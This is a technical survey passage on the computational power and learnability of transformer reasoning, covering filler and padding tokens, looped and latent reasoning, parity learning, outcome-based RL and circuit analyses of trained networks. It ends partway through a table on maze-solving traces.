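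In the first case, everything the system stores has to fit in the window, which has finitely many possible contents, so the system is a finite automaton. This agrees with Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem, in which the context grows with the memory the computation needs. In the second case, the stored text never gets longer than the input, because each step removes a token and adds one. A window of two tokens is enough to simulate any Turing machine with that much memory. If a step can add two tokens, the text can grow without limit.

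Being limited to regular languages matters less in practice than it sounds. A laptop with no external storage has the same limit, because it is also a finite automaton. A transformer's automaton can have an enormous number of states, since a window of 100,000 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500,000 possible contents.

Cui and colleagues point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex can replace earlier text with summaries, and that many systems let the model call external programs. If one of those programs can run arbitrary Python code with unlimited memory, the whole system is Turing-complete regardless of what the transformer can compute. Their analysis therefore limits the software that manages the context to simple operations, such as moving the window or adding a token.

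## Filler tokens, padding and continuous thoughts

Each written step gives a transformer another position to compute in and a token that carries the result of one pass into the first layer of the next. The automaton and Turing machine constructions need that token. In the cups example, the pass that moves the ball from the second place to the third depends on having c2 as its current token.

If the model has to write a dot at every step, it gets the extra positions, but the dots themselves record no results for it to read back. Researchers call such tokens filler, pause tokens or padding. The vectors at a dot's position can still hold intermediate results, because they depend on the earlier text, but each layer can use only what the layer below has computed. Suppose the first dot works out where the ball is after one move, the second where it is after two, and so on. Passing each result to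 the next dot takes a layer, so a 50-layer network can do this at most 50 times, however many dots it writes.

The dots are known in advance, so the network can process all of them in the same forward pass as the question. This makes filler much faster than a chain of thought, but it adds only width. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that the TC0 limit still applies. Adding polynomially many dots keeps the text polynomially long, so the circuit that simulates the network still has polynomial size and the same constant depth. Filler therefore doesn't solve the cups problem unless TC0 = NC1.

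### Looking for three items that cancel out

Extra width helps with problems that consist of many small, independent checks. Pfau and colleagues chose one such problem, 3SUM. Given a list of short rows of digits, the task is to decide whether any three rows add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both end in 0.

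An attention layer compares positions in pairs, but this problem requires finding three items that sum to zero. About n²/2 dots are enough to give each pair of items its own dot. Each dot can add its pair in one layer and look for a third item that cancels the sum in the next. The answer position then only has to check whether any dot found one.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer Llama model with 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples. On lists of six three-digit items, the model could learn the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots but only 66%, close to chance, without them, even when trained five times as long without dots. Some setting of the weights might still solve the longer lists without dots. Pfau and colleagues mention an estimate that a network of 10 million parameters is large enough to solve lists of up to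 10,000 items, although they consider the estimate unrealistic.

The model learned to use the dots only with special training data. Half of its examples had the pair sums written out in a fixed order, with no sum depending on another, and the other half had dots in place of the sums. When it trained on dots alone, with lists of 14 items, its accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than without dots. When it trained on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier ones, the skill failed to carry over to dots in eight of nine runs.

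### Padding reaches all of TC0

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof starts from a 1990 theorem that logical formulas about positions in a text can express every TC0 problem using "there is", "for all" and "for most pairs". For 3SUM, the formula is true when there are positions i, j and k whose items add up to zero.

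For an input of n items, a formula with k variables gets n^k padding tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With ten items and three variables x, y and z, token 472 could stand for x = 4, y = 7 and z = 2. The network computes these positions by division, fetches the three items with the layer-norm hash, and tests the condition at that token. To check "there is a z", each token averages the results (1 for true, 0 for false) of all the tokens that share its x and y. Such a z exists if the average is at least 1/n. "For most pairs" works the same way, except that the average must exceed 1/2. The number of layers depends on the formula but not on the length of the input.

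One set of weights handles inputs of every length. As before, the proof assumes saturated attention, log precision and a layer that can normalise part of a vector. The main practical obstacle is the amount of padding, since three variables and a 1,000-token input require a billion padding tokens. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* shows that softmax attention gives the same class if the network can sharpen its attention for longer inputs. Constant precision lowers the class to AC0, while wider vectors or more than logarithmic precision do not enlarge it.

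An exact match with TC0 doesn't show that padding helps, because transformers without padding might already solve all of TC0. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves, without any unproved assumption, that padding adds power, but only for constant precision. Its networks have a constant number of layers and vectors of length proportional to log n, and may use different weights for each input length n. They can solve every problem in AC0 with polynomially many pause tokens, but only some of those problems without them.

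London and Kanade's proof compares circuit sizes, but a simple count also shows the gap. Suppose the answer is looked up in an arbitrary table using only the first 2·log₂ n bits of the input. The table has n² rows, so an AC0 circuit can store it with one gate per row, and there are 2^(n²) different tables. A network without pause tokens has only about n·log n numbers in its position vectors and far fewer elsewhere. On long inputs, there are more tables than such networks, so at least one table can't be computed by any network without pause tokens.

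A weakness of London and Kanade's result is that part of the gain comes from extra storage. Each pause token has its own position vector, and their construction uses these vectors to store the circuit's wiring. If a simple procedure must generate the network for each length, they can prove a gain only for each fixed number of layers, and only with more than polynomially many pause tokens. At log precision they prove no separation, because known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak.

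### Positions that can see the whole question

Filler has another advantage in decoder-only models. It comes after the input, so it can attend to all of it, which most input positions can't. In Pfau and colleagues' second task, the model had to count the pairs of items that cancel out, but one of ten known shifts had scrambled the items' digits. Only the last input token identified the shift, so earlier positions couldn't undo it. When the filler repeated the scrambled items after that token, the best of five runs reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 78.7% without filler and 95.1% with the unscrambled items written out.

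Positions that attend to the whole input can also help transformers compute parity. Let t_j be 1 if the input has at least j ones, and 0 otherwise. Then t_1 − t_2 + t_3 − … is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. A network can compute all the t_j in parallel, but each depends on the entire input. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. A standard decoder's accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. Letting every position attend to the whole input kept accuracy nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and a decoder with n pause tokens did even better.

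None of these networks learned parity from the final answer alone, so London and Kanade also trained them to predict intermediate values. The standard decoder learned from running parities while the others learned from the t_j, so their results aren't entirely comparable.

### Filler in recent language models

Pfau and colleagues report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks. More recent models often do gain, without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on multiplying four-digit numbers and on arithmetic with five to seven nested operations. The models had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers 1 to 100 before the answer. These are some of the results, in per cent correct.

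| Model | Arithmetic: without → with filler | Multiplication: without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7 → 91.7 | 65.7 → 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | 98.5 → 100.0 |

Selection effects may have influenced the figures for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models, because their interfaces don't let users write the beginning of the model's reply. The large gain for Opus 4.6 is therefore uncertain. GPT-5.5 was already so accurate that filler could hardly improve its accuracy.

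*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that filler tokens improved the accuracy of two open-weight models. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to 72%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the gain comes from positions that can attend to the question.

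Repeating the question can also help. Baherwani and colleagues credit this finding to Ryan Greenblatt, who tested recent models in 2025. In another of his experiments, which Brauer and colleagues cite, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require three linked facts.

Brauer and colleagues examined the networks' internal states because better accuracy alone doesn't show that a model computes anything at the filler positions. They converted each vector at those positions into the token it most resembled, and found the intermediate values of the calculation. They also copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one question's run into another's. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

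On these equations, filler and written steps also differ in where the intermediate values appear. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 worked through the chain of values in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same layer order but spread over the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. So the filler runs looked like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, which fits the theory. The large gains on these equations don't contradict the TC0 limit, because the chains are only a few operations long and fit within the network's layers.

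Some of the benefit must come from something other than computation at the filler positions. In Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked these positions from attending to anything before them, so they could no longer compute anything about the question. On multiplication without worked examples in the prompt, the gain remained. The type of filler also matters, and the types that hurt Qwen most without examples helped it most with five or ten examples. In all these tests, filler helped much less than written reasoning.

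### Reading back a vector

A token doesn't need a readable meaning to carry a result. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained language models to reason in a reserved vocabulary of tokens that initially meant nothing. The models matched ordinary written reasoning on several benchmarks with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. The model chooses each of these tokens and reads it back, so they can serve the same function as written steps and aren't filler in the sense used here.

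Other designs pass vectors between steps instead of tokens. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", uses the final layer's output vector at the last position as the input at the next position. A looped transformer passes on the vectors at all positions each time it repeats its layers. Both add serial depth, as written steps do, but can pass on much more information per step. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits.

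A looped transformer can do work in parallel. To combine 1,024 shuffles, a model that writes one product per token needs about 1,000 steps, while the looped transformer can use the doubling method and finish after ten loops. In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) prove more generally that latent steps, their term for Coconut steps and loops, can simulate a circuit layer by layer instead of gate by gate.

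The comparison uses the classes TC^k, which are defined like TC0 but allow circuits of depth proportional to (log n)^k. With (log n)^k latent steps, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC^k. With the same number of written steps, they can solve only problems in TC^(k−1), because a constant-depth circuit can simulate a block of log n written steps, and (log n)^k steps make up only (log n)^(k−1) blocks. Latent steps therefore solve strictly more problems if TC^(k−1) ≠ TC^k. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the cups problem is an example for k = 1, since latent reasoning can solve it in a logarithmic number of steps and written reasoning can't.

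Xu and Sato allow a separate network for each input length and vectors whose length grows polynomially. Merrill and Sabharwal need neither, because padding supplies the width. They prove that a single looped transformer with polynomial padding and (log n)^k loops can solve any given problem in TC^k, and that no such transformer can solve a problem outside TC^k. Padded transformers that loop any fixed power of log n times can therefore solve only problems in NC, the union of the TC^k classes, whereas transformers that write polynomially many steps can solve every problem in P, which most complexity theorists believe is larger than NC.

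A model can take fewer steps and still do more computation. Ten loops over a 1,000-token input update 10,000 positions, while writing 1,000 tokens adds only 1,000 positions to the input's own 1,000. Xu and Sato argue that the number of steps is still a fair measure of waiting time, since hardware can update many positions in parallel.

In Xu and Sato's experiments with small models, six loops (log₂ 64) were enough to combine 64 shuffles perfectly. With four loops, accuracy was 0.8%, about what guessing among 120 arrangements would give. Models with written steps needed 32 steps and also scored 0.8% with 16. On edit distance, however, models scored 94.8% with 64 written steps and 90.7% with eight loops. Xu and Sato tested looped models but not Coconut, which they found harder to train.

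### Sampled tokens as coin tosses

Earlier work that Xu and Sato cite shows that a looped transformer can reproduce any deterministic chain of thought in the same number of iterations. But real models usually sample their tokens, and later passes can use these random choices, so a chain of thought can carry out a randomised algorithm. Xu and Sato's latent models, however, compute deterministically between output tokens.

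Xu and Sato's second separation uses approximate counting. One such problem is estimating how many settings of n variables satisfy at least one of several conditions, such as "a and not b" or "b and c". A randomised algorithm can, with high probability, estimate this number to within any chosen percentage in polynomial time. They report that no deterministic algorithm is known to do the same.

They assume that some self-reducible counting problem has a randomised method of this kind but no deterministic one. A problem is self-reducible if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same type. Under this assumption, polynomially many sampled steps can approximate the count, but polynomially many latent steps can't.

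The same gap appears when a model has to generate a random solution, one symbol at a time, with every solution equally likely. The correct probability of the next symbol is the number of solutions that match the symbols so far and continue with it, divided by the number that match the symbols so far. A latent model has to calculate this ratio deterministically, which again requires solving the counting problem.

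This assumption is much less secure than TC0 ≠ NC1. Most complexity theorists expect that randomness doesn't enlarge the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. The circuit lower bounds that they expect to prove this would also turn every randomised counting method of this kind into a deterministic one. The separation also requires that latent models have no randomness between output tokens. If they received random bits with the input, they could run the same randomised algorithms.

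## Whether training finds the constructions

The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most reduces the error on a set of examples. This can fail. The examples may not contain enough information to identify the right function, and even if they do, gradient descent may not find it in a reasonable time.

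### Why the final answer teaches so little

The standard hard case is computing the parity of k out of n input bits. The k positions are the same for every input, but the network isn't given them.

There are about 1.8 × 10^18 ways to choose which 32 of 64 bits count toward a parity. The parities of any two different sets agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a network that has found 31 of the 32 bits scores no better than one that has found none. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) starts from a known theorem that quantifies this difficulty. The variance of the gradient across the candidate sets is at most F²/N, where N is the number of sets and F limits how strongly the network's output can change with its weights. In this example, the part of the gradient that depends on the right set is typically less than a billionth of F, and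 small numerical errors can hide it.

They extend this result to training on a finite number of examples. If k is a fixed fraction of n and there are exponentially many examples, no method that uses polynomially many gradients does noticeably better than always answering 0, halfway between the two possible answers of −1 and 1. With polynomially many examples, the guarantee is weaker. The proof assumes that each gradient contains a tiny worst-case error and that the network processes each example separately. Gaussian elimination avoids this limit by comparing examples, and it finds the set from about n examples in about n³ operations.

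Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* that a transformer can fail here even when it is expressive enough. They give weights that let a simplified one-layer transformer compute the parity of k of the n input bits in a single pass, for large n and a k somewhat smaller than n. They also prove that if training goes through the data only a constant number of times and the network has less than about n·k bits of memory, it needs a number of examples exponential in k to do better than guessing. With so little memory, the weights can't retain enough of the examples to work out which bits count.

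### Supervising every step

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, used a very simple linear predictor trained on inputs, each followed by all T correct tokens, including the intermediate steps. The predictor has a separate set of weights for each step. It scores each possible next token by adding up the weights for the tokens at all earlier positions, then outputs the token with the highest score.

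During training the predictor always reads the correct earlier tokens, so the T steps become T separate linear problems, which existing methods solve efficiently. If each step is wrong on at most a fraction ε/T of the inputs, then at most a fraction ε of the inputs have an error anywhere in their chain. On the rest, the predictor also gets the chain right when it reads its own output, because the first token is correct, so the second step reads the same tokens as in training and is correct too, and so on.

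A linear predictor can't compute whether exactly one of x and y is 1 without intermediate tokens. It can if it first generates the token a = x AND y, because the answer is 1 exactly when x + y − 2a is at least 1. By generating one token per gate, it can simulate any circuit of linear threshold gates, and polynomial-size circuits of this kind can carry out any polynomial-time algorithm on inputs of a given length. A linear predictor can therefore efficiently learn to approximate any function computable in polynomial time from a suitable dataset.

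The difficulty has moved to the dataset, because someone who already knows the algorithm has to write out the value of every gate for every example. Malach calls the number of tokens this requires the problem's "length complexity", and shows that shorter chains can make each step harder to learn. The parity of 64 bits takes 63 steps if each step combines two bits, and nine if each combines eight. But learning the first step then means picking out one of about 4.4 billion sets of eight bits, instead of one of 2,016 pairs.

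For four-digit multiplication at least, the written working mattered more than the architecture in one experiment. A network with 775 million parameters and no attention, trained on fully written-out working, got 96.9% of 1,000 held-out products exactly right, the same score as a fine-tuned transformer with seven billion parameters.

### Parity by gradient descent

Kim and Suzuki prove a similar result for a transformer with one layer and one softmax attention head. In their training data, k is a power of two and each example includes k − 1 intermediate parities. The first parities combine pairs of the relevant bits, the next combine pairs of those results, and so on up a tree. During training, the network receives the correct earlier values (teacher forcing). If the number of examples grows slightly faster than n², then with high probability over the random examples, a single gradient update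 with a suitable step size is enough for the network to generate the whole chain unaided, with an error that shrinks as n grows.

The proof represents bits as −1 and 1, so the parity of two bits is their product. The gradient is made of totals, each found by multiplying a step's correct value by two earlier values and adding up the results over N examples. If those two values are the step's inputs, the product is always 1 and the total is N. Otherwise the products usually cancel out, leaving a total of roughly √N, so the step's two inputs stand out. For 64 bits with k = 32, the search among 10^18 sets becomes 31 searches, each among fewer than 4,400 pairs.

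This network has little else to learn, though, because Kim and Suzuki fix its feedforward block in advance to turn the average of two bits into their parity, and its attention scores depend only on position.

They also remove teacher forcing, so the network must build on its own earlier output. Mistakes then spread up the tree and overwhelm the gradient. To prevent this, they process each level of the tree at once and round the weights to whole numbers. They also use extra unlabelled inputs to detect levels that haven't learned anything yet, and switch off the levels that follow. The network then learns one level per update, so k = 32 takes five updates. Training still compares every intermediate value with the correct one, so the network isn't learning from final answers alone.

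In experiments with 64 bits, k = 32 and 100,000 examples, the network trained only on answers never did better than guessing. A network trained on all the steps solved the problem when it had either teacher forcing or the check. Without either, it reduced its errors on the steps but never got the final answer.

Wen and colleagues use a chain that adds the relevant bits one at a time, and their network also has to learn part of the feedforward block. With high probability, it reaches perfect accuracy after a constant number of updates on roughly n examples, up to logarithmic factors. Given the previous step, only one other bit is correlated with the next value. The feedforward weights pick up this correlation first, attention then concentrates almost entirely on that bit, and finally the feedforward block learns the right output. Without the steps, no single bit is correlated with the answer,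 so this process can't start.

Standard small transformers behaved much the same way. On 100 bits, a one-layer network with chain-of-thought steps learned every case tested from k = 20 to k = 100. Without the steps, it failed to learn within ten million examples once k reached 4.

Repeating the data weakens the contrast between networks with and without chain-of-thought steps. On 20 bits with k = 6, most networks without steps reached perfect accuracy after 1,000 passes through 10,000 examples, although networks with steps needed only five passes. A four-layer network without steps succeeded on 50,000 repeated examples but failed on a million. The exponential lower bound doesn't cover training on repeated data.

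### Learning from final answers

People rarely write down every step of a computation, so it matters how much a model can learn from questions and answers alone. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) compares learning from such data with learning from data that also includes the intermediate steps, for a generator that uses the same weights at every step, as a transformer does.

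The VC dimension D measures the richness of a class of next-token generators. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label with yes and no in every possible way. If the training data contain complete chains of T steps, a number of examples proportional to D·log T is enough. With answers alone, the number is proportional to D·T. For some classes this growth is unavoidable, because any learner with fewer than D·T/2 answer-only examples is likely to get at least a quarter of the inputs wrong. A complete chain helps because it supplies T examples of the same next-token generator. Malach's predictors have separate weights for each step, so each set of weights gets only one example per chain.

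A second bound doesn't depend on T. If the class is finite, the number of examples need only grow with the logarithm of its size, even with answers alone. For a network with fixed-precision weights, that logarithm is the total number of bits in the weights. Answers can therefore contain enough information to identify a good network, however long its chains are, but finding that network may take too much computation. With complete chains, learning is efficient whenever a single step can be learned efficiently. Joshi and colleagues show that this isn't always true with answers alone. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every polynomial-time function from inputs and answers.

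Their bounds leave factors of log T unsettled. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) continues the comparison in the same framework, and *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) examines whether learning to write a long chain takes more examples than learning to predict one token.

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train on answers. The model writes its own chains of thought, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task where this works. The prompt lists the links of two separate one-way chains of n points each, in any order, followed by a starting point. The model writes points until it writes the last point of either chain, and earns a reward if that chain contains the starting point. Unless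 TC0 = NC1, no network with a fixed number of layers can answer this in one pass for every n.

The model receives the same reward whether it walks straight along the chain or repeatedly goes backwards before reaching the right end. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training a one-layer transformer with linear attention (attention without the softmax) leads to the direct walk in polynomial time, provided enough training examples start near the end of their chain. The trained model also handles starting points farther from the end than any it trained on. If the share of examples that start near the end shrinks towards zero, the model's behaviour hardly changes even after exponentially long training.

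A plausible reason is that a short random walk often reaches the right end before switching to the other chain, so its reward gives some evidence of which steps were useful. A long random walk switches chains so often that its reward is nearly random. When the starting points are spread evenly along chains of 100 points, about 5% lie within five steps of the end.

The theorem assumes that the model starts with at least a slight tendency towards useful steps. It also restricts the output to points in the graph, so the model can't use its own notation.

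### Inputs longer than those in training

The constructions for automata and Turing machines handle inputs of any length with one set of weights. The networks in the parity theorems don't, because they learn separate attention weights or vectors for each position.

Jiang and colleagues, whose counter-machine construction showed that softmax transformers are Turing-complete, also prove that an idealised learner can generalise to inputs of all lengths on some problems. For each training length i, the learner picks a transformer that writes the correct chain on all texts of up to i tokens, preferring simpler and smaller ones. The result applies if a program in a small counting language can solve the problem with intermediate steps. Such a program chooses each next token using a list of conditions, which can count earlier tokens, add and compare the counts, and combine the results with "and",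 "or" and "not". If such a program exists, then once the training length is large enough, every transformer the learner picks is correct on inputs of all lengths.

Roughly speaking, only finitely many transformers are as simple as a correct one, and each wrong one makes its first mistake at some particular length. Once training covers inputs up to the longest of these lengths, only correct ones are left. The theorem doesn't give that length, and gradient descent might not choose among transformers the way the idealised learner does.

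Jiang and colleagues trained small Llama-style networks from scratch on five arithmetic problems: recognising primes, powers of two, divisibility, greatest common divisors and products. Unary inputs represent 5 as aaaaa, and binary inputs represent it as 101. All training inputs had lengths of 1 to 100. The table gives the range of accuracies over the five problems.

| Input format | Lengths 1–100 | Lengths 101–200 | Lengths 201–300 |
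|---|---|---|---|
| Unary, no position information | 99.9–100% | 99.96–100% | 99.7–100% |
| Binary, relative positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Binary, no position information | 64.4–95% | 0.02–0.4% | 0% |

The theory predicts this pattern, since unary problems depend only on counts and binary ones depend on order. The perfect scores on binary problems support the construction less directly than they seem to. On an input of 100 binary digits, the construction would write more than 2^100 tokens before its counter machine took a single step, so no network can have carried it out in full at that size.

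Transformers do much worse on other tasks. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer without position vectors to write the running results of sequences of up to 20 operations. It wrote the whole chain correctly for 99% of sequences of length 20 and 98.3% of length 21, but only 52.7% of length 23, 8.8% of length 25 and none of length 30. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, was perfect at every length. Each step requires the next unread input, and identifying that input depends on order, so the counting theorem doesn't obviously guarantee success here.

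The construction for finite automata would have passed this test. A network can therefore produce exactly the construction's tokens at the lengths it trained on without having learned a method that works at every length.

### The attention heads that fetch the next input

Examining the circuit inside a trained network can reveal more than measuring its accuracy. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on tasks such as parity, where each input updates a state. Each training sequence contains the inputs x_1 … x_L, an end marker, and then the states s_1 … s_L.

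Before training, they worked out how such a network could compute the next state. The first head finds the end marker and fetches its position. Subtracting that from the current position gives the number of inputs already used. The second head then fetches the next input x_t, and the second feedforward block combines it with the previous state. They call this arrangement an iteration head.

The trained networks did develop it. On parity inputs of length 29, the first head attended to the end marker at every written step, and the second moved along the input one symbol at a time. Forcing attention into this pattern left accuracy perfect, while removing either head's attention to its target reduced accuracy to near chance. In these networks the previous state is the current token and the heads attend to the input, whereas *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes iteration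 heads as attending to the model's earlier output.

Cabannes and colleagues also tested whether the lookup is separate from the rule that updates the state. They trained a network to copy its input, then retrained only the second feedforward block on parity, and the network reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data. Training first on an easier task also helped. The rule "multiply the state by the input and add 1, modulo 11" is easier to learn than parity, perhaps because its result depends on the order of the inputs and fewer methods can solve it. After 200 passes on this rule, a network needed fewer than 30 more to learn parity, compared with about 1,000 from scratch.

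Gradient descent sometimes found circuits other than the constructions. Some networks with short vectors combined neighbouring inputs in the first layer, so the second head only had to attend to every other position. Even one-layer networks learned to write correct parity chains. With very short vectors, networks that answered directly did better on parity of up to 32 bits than networks that wrote steps, because adding up the bits was easier than subtracting positions.

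### Automaton states in the neurons

Zhang and colleagues examined a larger network, a 12-layer model of the GPT-2 type. They used three groups, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone, each with 60 elements:

- addition modulo 60
- pairs of an even shuffle of four objects and a number modulo 5 (an even shuffle is one made from an even number of swaps)
- the even shuffles of five objects.

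TC0 circuits can solve the first two, while the third is NC1-complete. The model reads a sequence of elements and writes the running product after each one. A sequence counts as correct only if every product is right.

The transformer with steps was nearly perfect on all three groups, on sequences up to about 100 times as long as its number of layers. A transformer with pause tokens, a looped transformer and one with added recurrence all stayed accurate on longer sequences than a plain transformer did, but each lost accuracy as the sequences grew. They failed on the second group as well as the third, so a limit to TC0 can't fully explain their failures. The simple recurrent network and the LSTM also learned all three groups. When each training sequence used only one part of a group and the test sequences mixed the parts, the transformer with steps remained perfect and the LSTM failed. The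 comparison isn't quite even, because most of the rival models labelled the input positions instead of writing a chain, though they trained on the same correct values.

Zhang and colleagues used activation patching to find the components responsible. They ran the network on two prompts with different next states, copied one component's output from one run into the other, and measured how much the prediction changed. On the even shuffles of five objects, the components with the largest effect were the first feedforward block, at the position of the next input, and the last few feedforward blocks, at the current position. The final block alone accounted for 72% of the increase in the correct state's score. Single attention heads had little effect, but the network still depended on attention. When the researchers blocked attention from the current position to the next input, they could no longer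 read that input from the vectors at the current position.

They then looked at individual neurons, the units of a feedforward block. There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 combinations of a previous state and an input, and 60 of them lead to each next state. For each neuron, they took the 60 combinations with the highest scores and compared them with the 60 that lead to a given state. They counted an overlap of at least 12 as a match. In the last layer, 90% of the neurons matched a state, and 15.5% matched perfectly. In the layer before, 79.6% matched a state, and in the one before that, 38.7% did.

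These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The score multiplies the neuron's activity by how much its output favours the correct next state, so it already depends on the correct transition table. A neuron equally active for every combination would still match perfectly if its output favoured one state. Zhang and colleagues compare the percentages with a random overlap of one in 60, which doesn't account for this.

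Their other measurements use only neuron activity and are more convincing. When the next state was q, 79.7% of the most active neurons in the last layer were assigned to q. At a given step, prompts activated almost the same neurons if they led to the same state, and almost entirely different neurons if they led to different states. The researchers found similar patterns for the other two groups and in a model about six times as large.

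### Skipped steps and wrong states

Real explanations often skip steps, so Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on chains with randomly missing states. The vectors at the current position then contained the next state and the two after it, with later states appearing in deeper layers. Suppressing the next state also removed the one after it, so the network was computing the states in sequence through its layers, using depth in place of some written steps.

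They also inserted errors into the chain. A wrong state before the last one made almost no difference, but a wrong last state reduced accuracy on the next token to 1.7%. The construction would behave the same way, since it reads only the last state and correctly computes the next state from it, even if it is wrong.

After training on chains with such errors, accuracy rose to 89.6%. The network had learned to recover the correct state from the vectors one position earlier, where it had computed that state before the wrong token replaced it. Blocking the last layer's attention to that position removed this ability. The construction passes the state on only through the written token, but the trained network had a second route. That route can get past a single error, but using it at every step would run into the same depth limit that applies to filler tokens.

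### The construction and the trained circuits, part by part

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finite automata has three main parts, and the trained networks have a counterpart to each.

| Part | Construction | Cabannes and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous state | last written token | last written token | last written token, with a backup in earlier vectors after training on errors |
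| Finding the next input | compares hashes of fractions | subtracts learned positions | heads fetch the input directly, and on longer sequences also use the separator |
| Computing the next state | one unit per combination of state and input | mainly the second feedforward block | mainly the last three feedforward blocks, with many neurons per state |

The trained networks differ most from the construction in the lookup. Neither study found anything like the layer-norm hash. The position vectors that Cabannes and colleagues trained exist only for the lengths in their data. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, unlike in the construction, some heads also gathered information about the whole input at the separator between input and chain, and later steps could retrieve it from there.

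The trained network implements the transition rule in feedforward blocks, as the construction does, but in a different form. For a group of 60 elements, the construction's table needs 3,600 units, and a feedforward block in the smallest GPT-2 model has only 3,072. The trained network spreads the rule over several blocks and uses neurons that respond to many combinations of state and input that give the same result.

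The match in the first row was almost guaranteed, because both studies trained their networks on the same states that the construction writes. Gradient descent still had to find a way to look up the inputs and apply the rule, but the training data specified what to write at each step. Ran-Milo and colleagues' model had no such examples and still learned to write one point of the chain after another, but it could write only points, so it had few other ways to record its progress.

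## How large reasoning models use their written steps

Large reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning on final answers, to write long chains of thought before they reply. Unlike with most of the small networks in the previous section, nobody specifies what these chains should contain, so only experiments can show whether they hold intermediate results.

The cups construction suggests four requirements that researchers can test on a large model.

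| Requirement | In the cups construction | How to test it on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| The tokens hold intermediate results | each token names the ball's place | check the steps, or stop the model early and ask for an answer |
| Later passes read them | the last state is the next pass's current token | delete the text, replace it with filler, or block attention to it |
| Changing a token changes the answer to match | c4 instead of c3 leads to a different final place | edit the text, or swap in text from another problem |
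| The number of steps grows with the problem | one token per move | compare chain length with problem size |

A model has to meet these requirements only if it can't solve the problem in one pass. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compared brief direct answers with written reasoning in three models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, but by at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, two multiple-choice tests that rely mostly on knowledge. Pan and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks that found the same pattern. These results suggest that even a few dependent operations are hard for a model of this size to do in one pass. They don't support Kurtulush's description of the mathematics problems as P-complete, because GSM8K questions take only two to eight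 steps and any finite list of questions is in AC0.

### Intermediate results in the text

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. They stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, repeating this 100 times. Sentences that carried out a calculation changed the distribution of answers the most. This is consistent with the sentences holding intermediate results, but the vectors stored at those positions could also hold them, as they do with filler.

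In a counterexample from *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 maze. Before the path, each training example contained a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing the cells it considered and their estimated distances. For a second dataset, they shuffled the traces so that each maze came with the trace from a different maze. The table shows the percentage of test mazes that each model solved.

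| Training mazes | Test mazes | No traces | Correct traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
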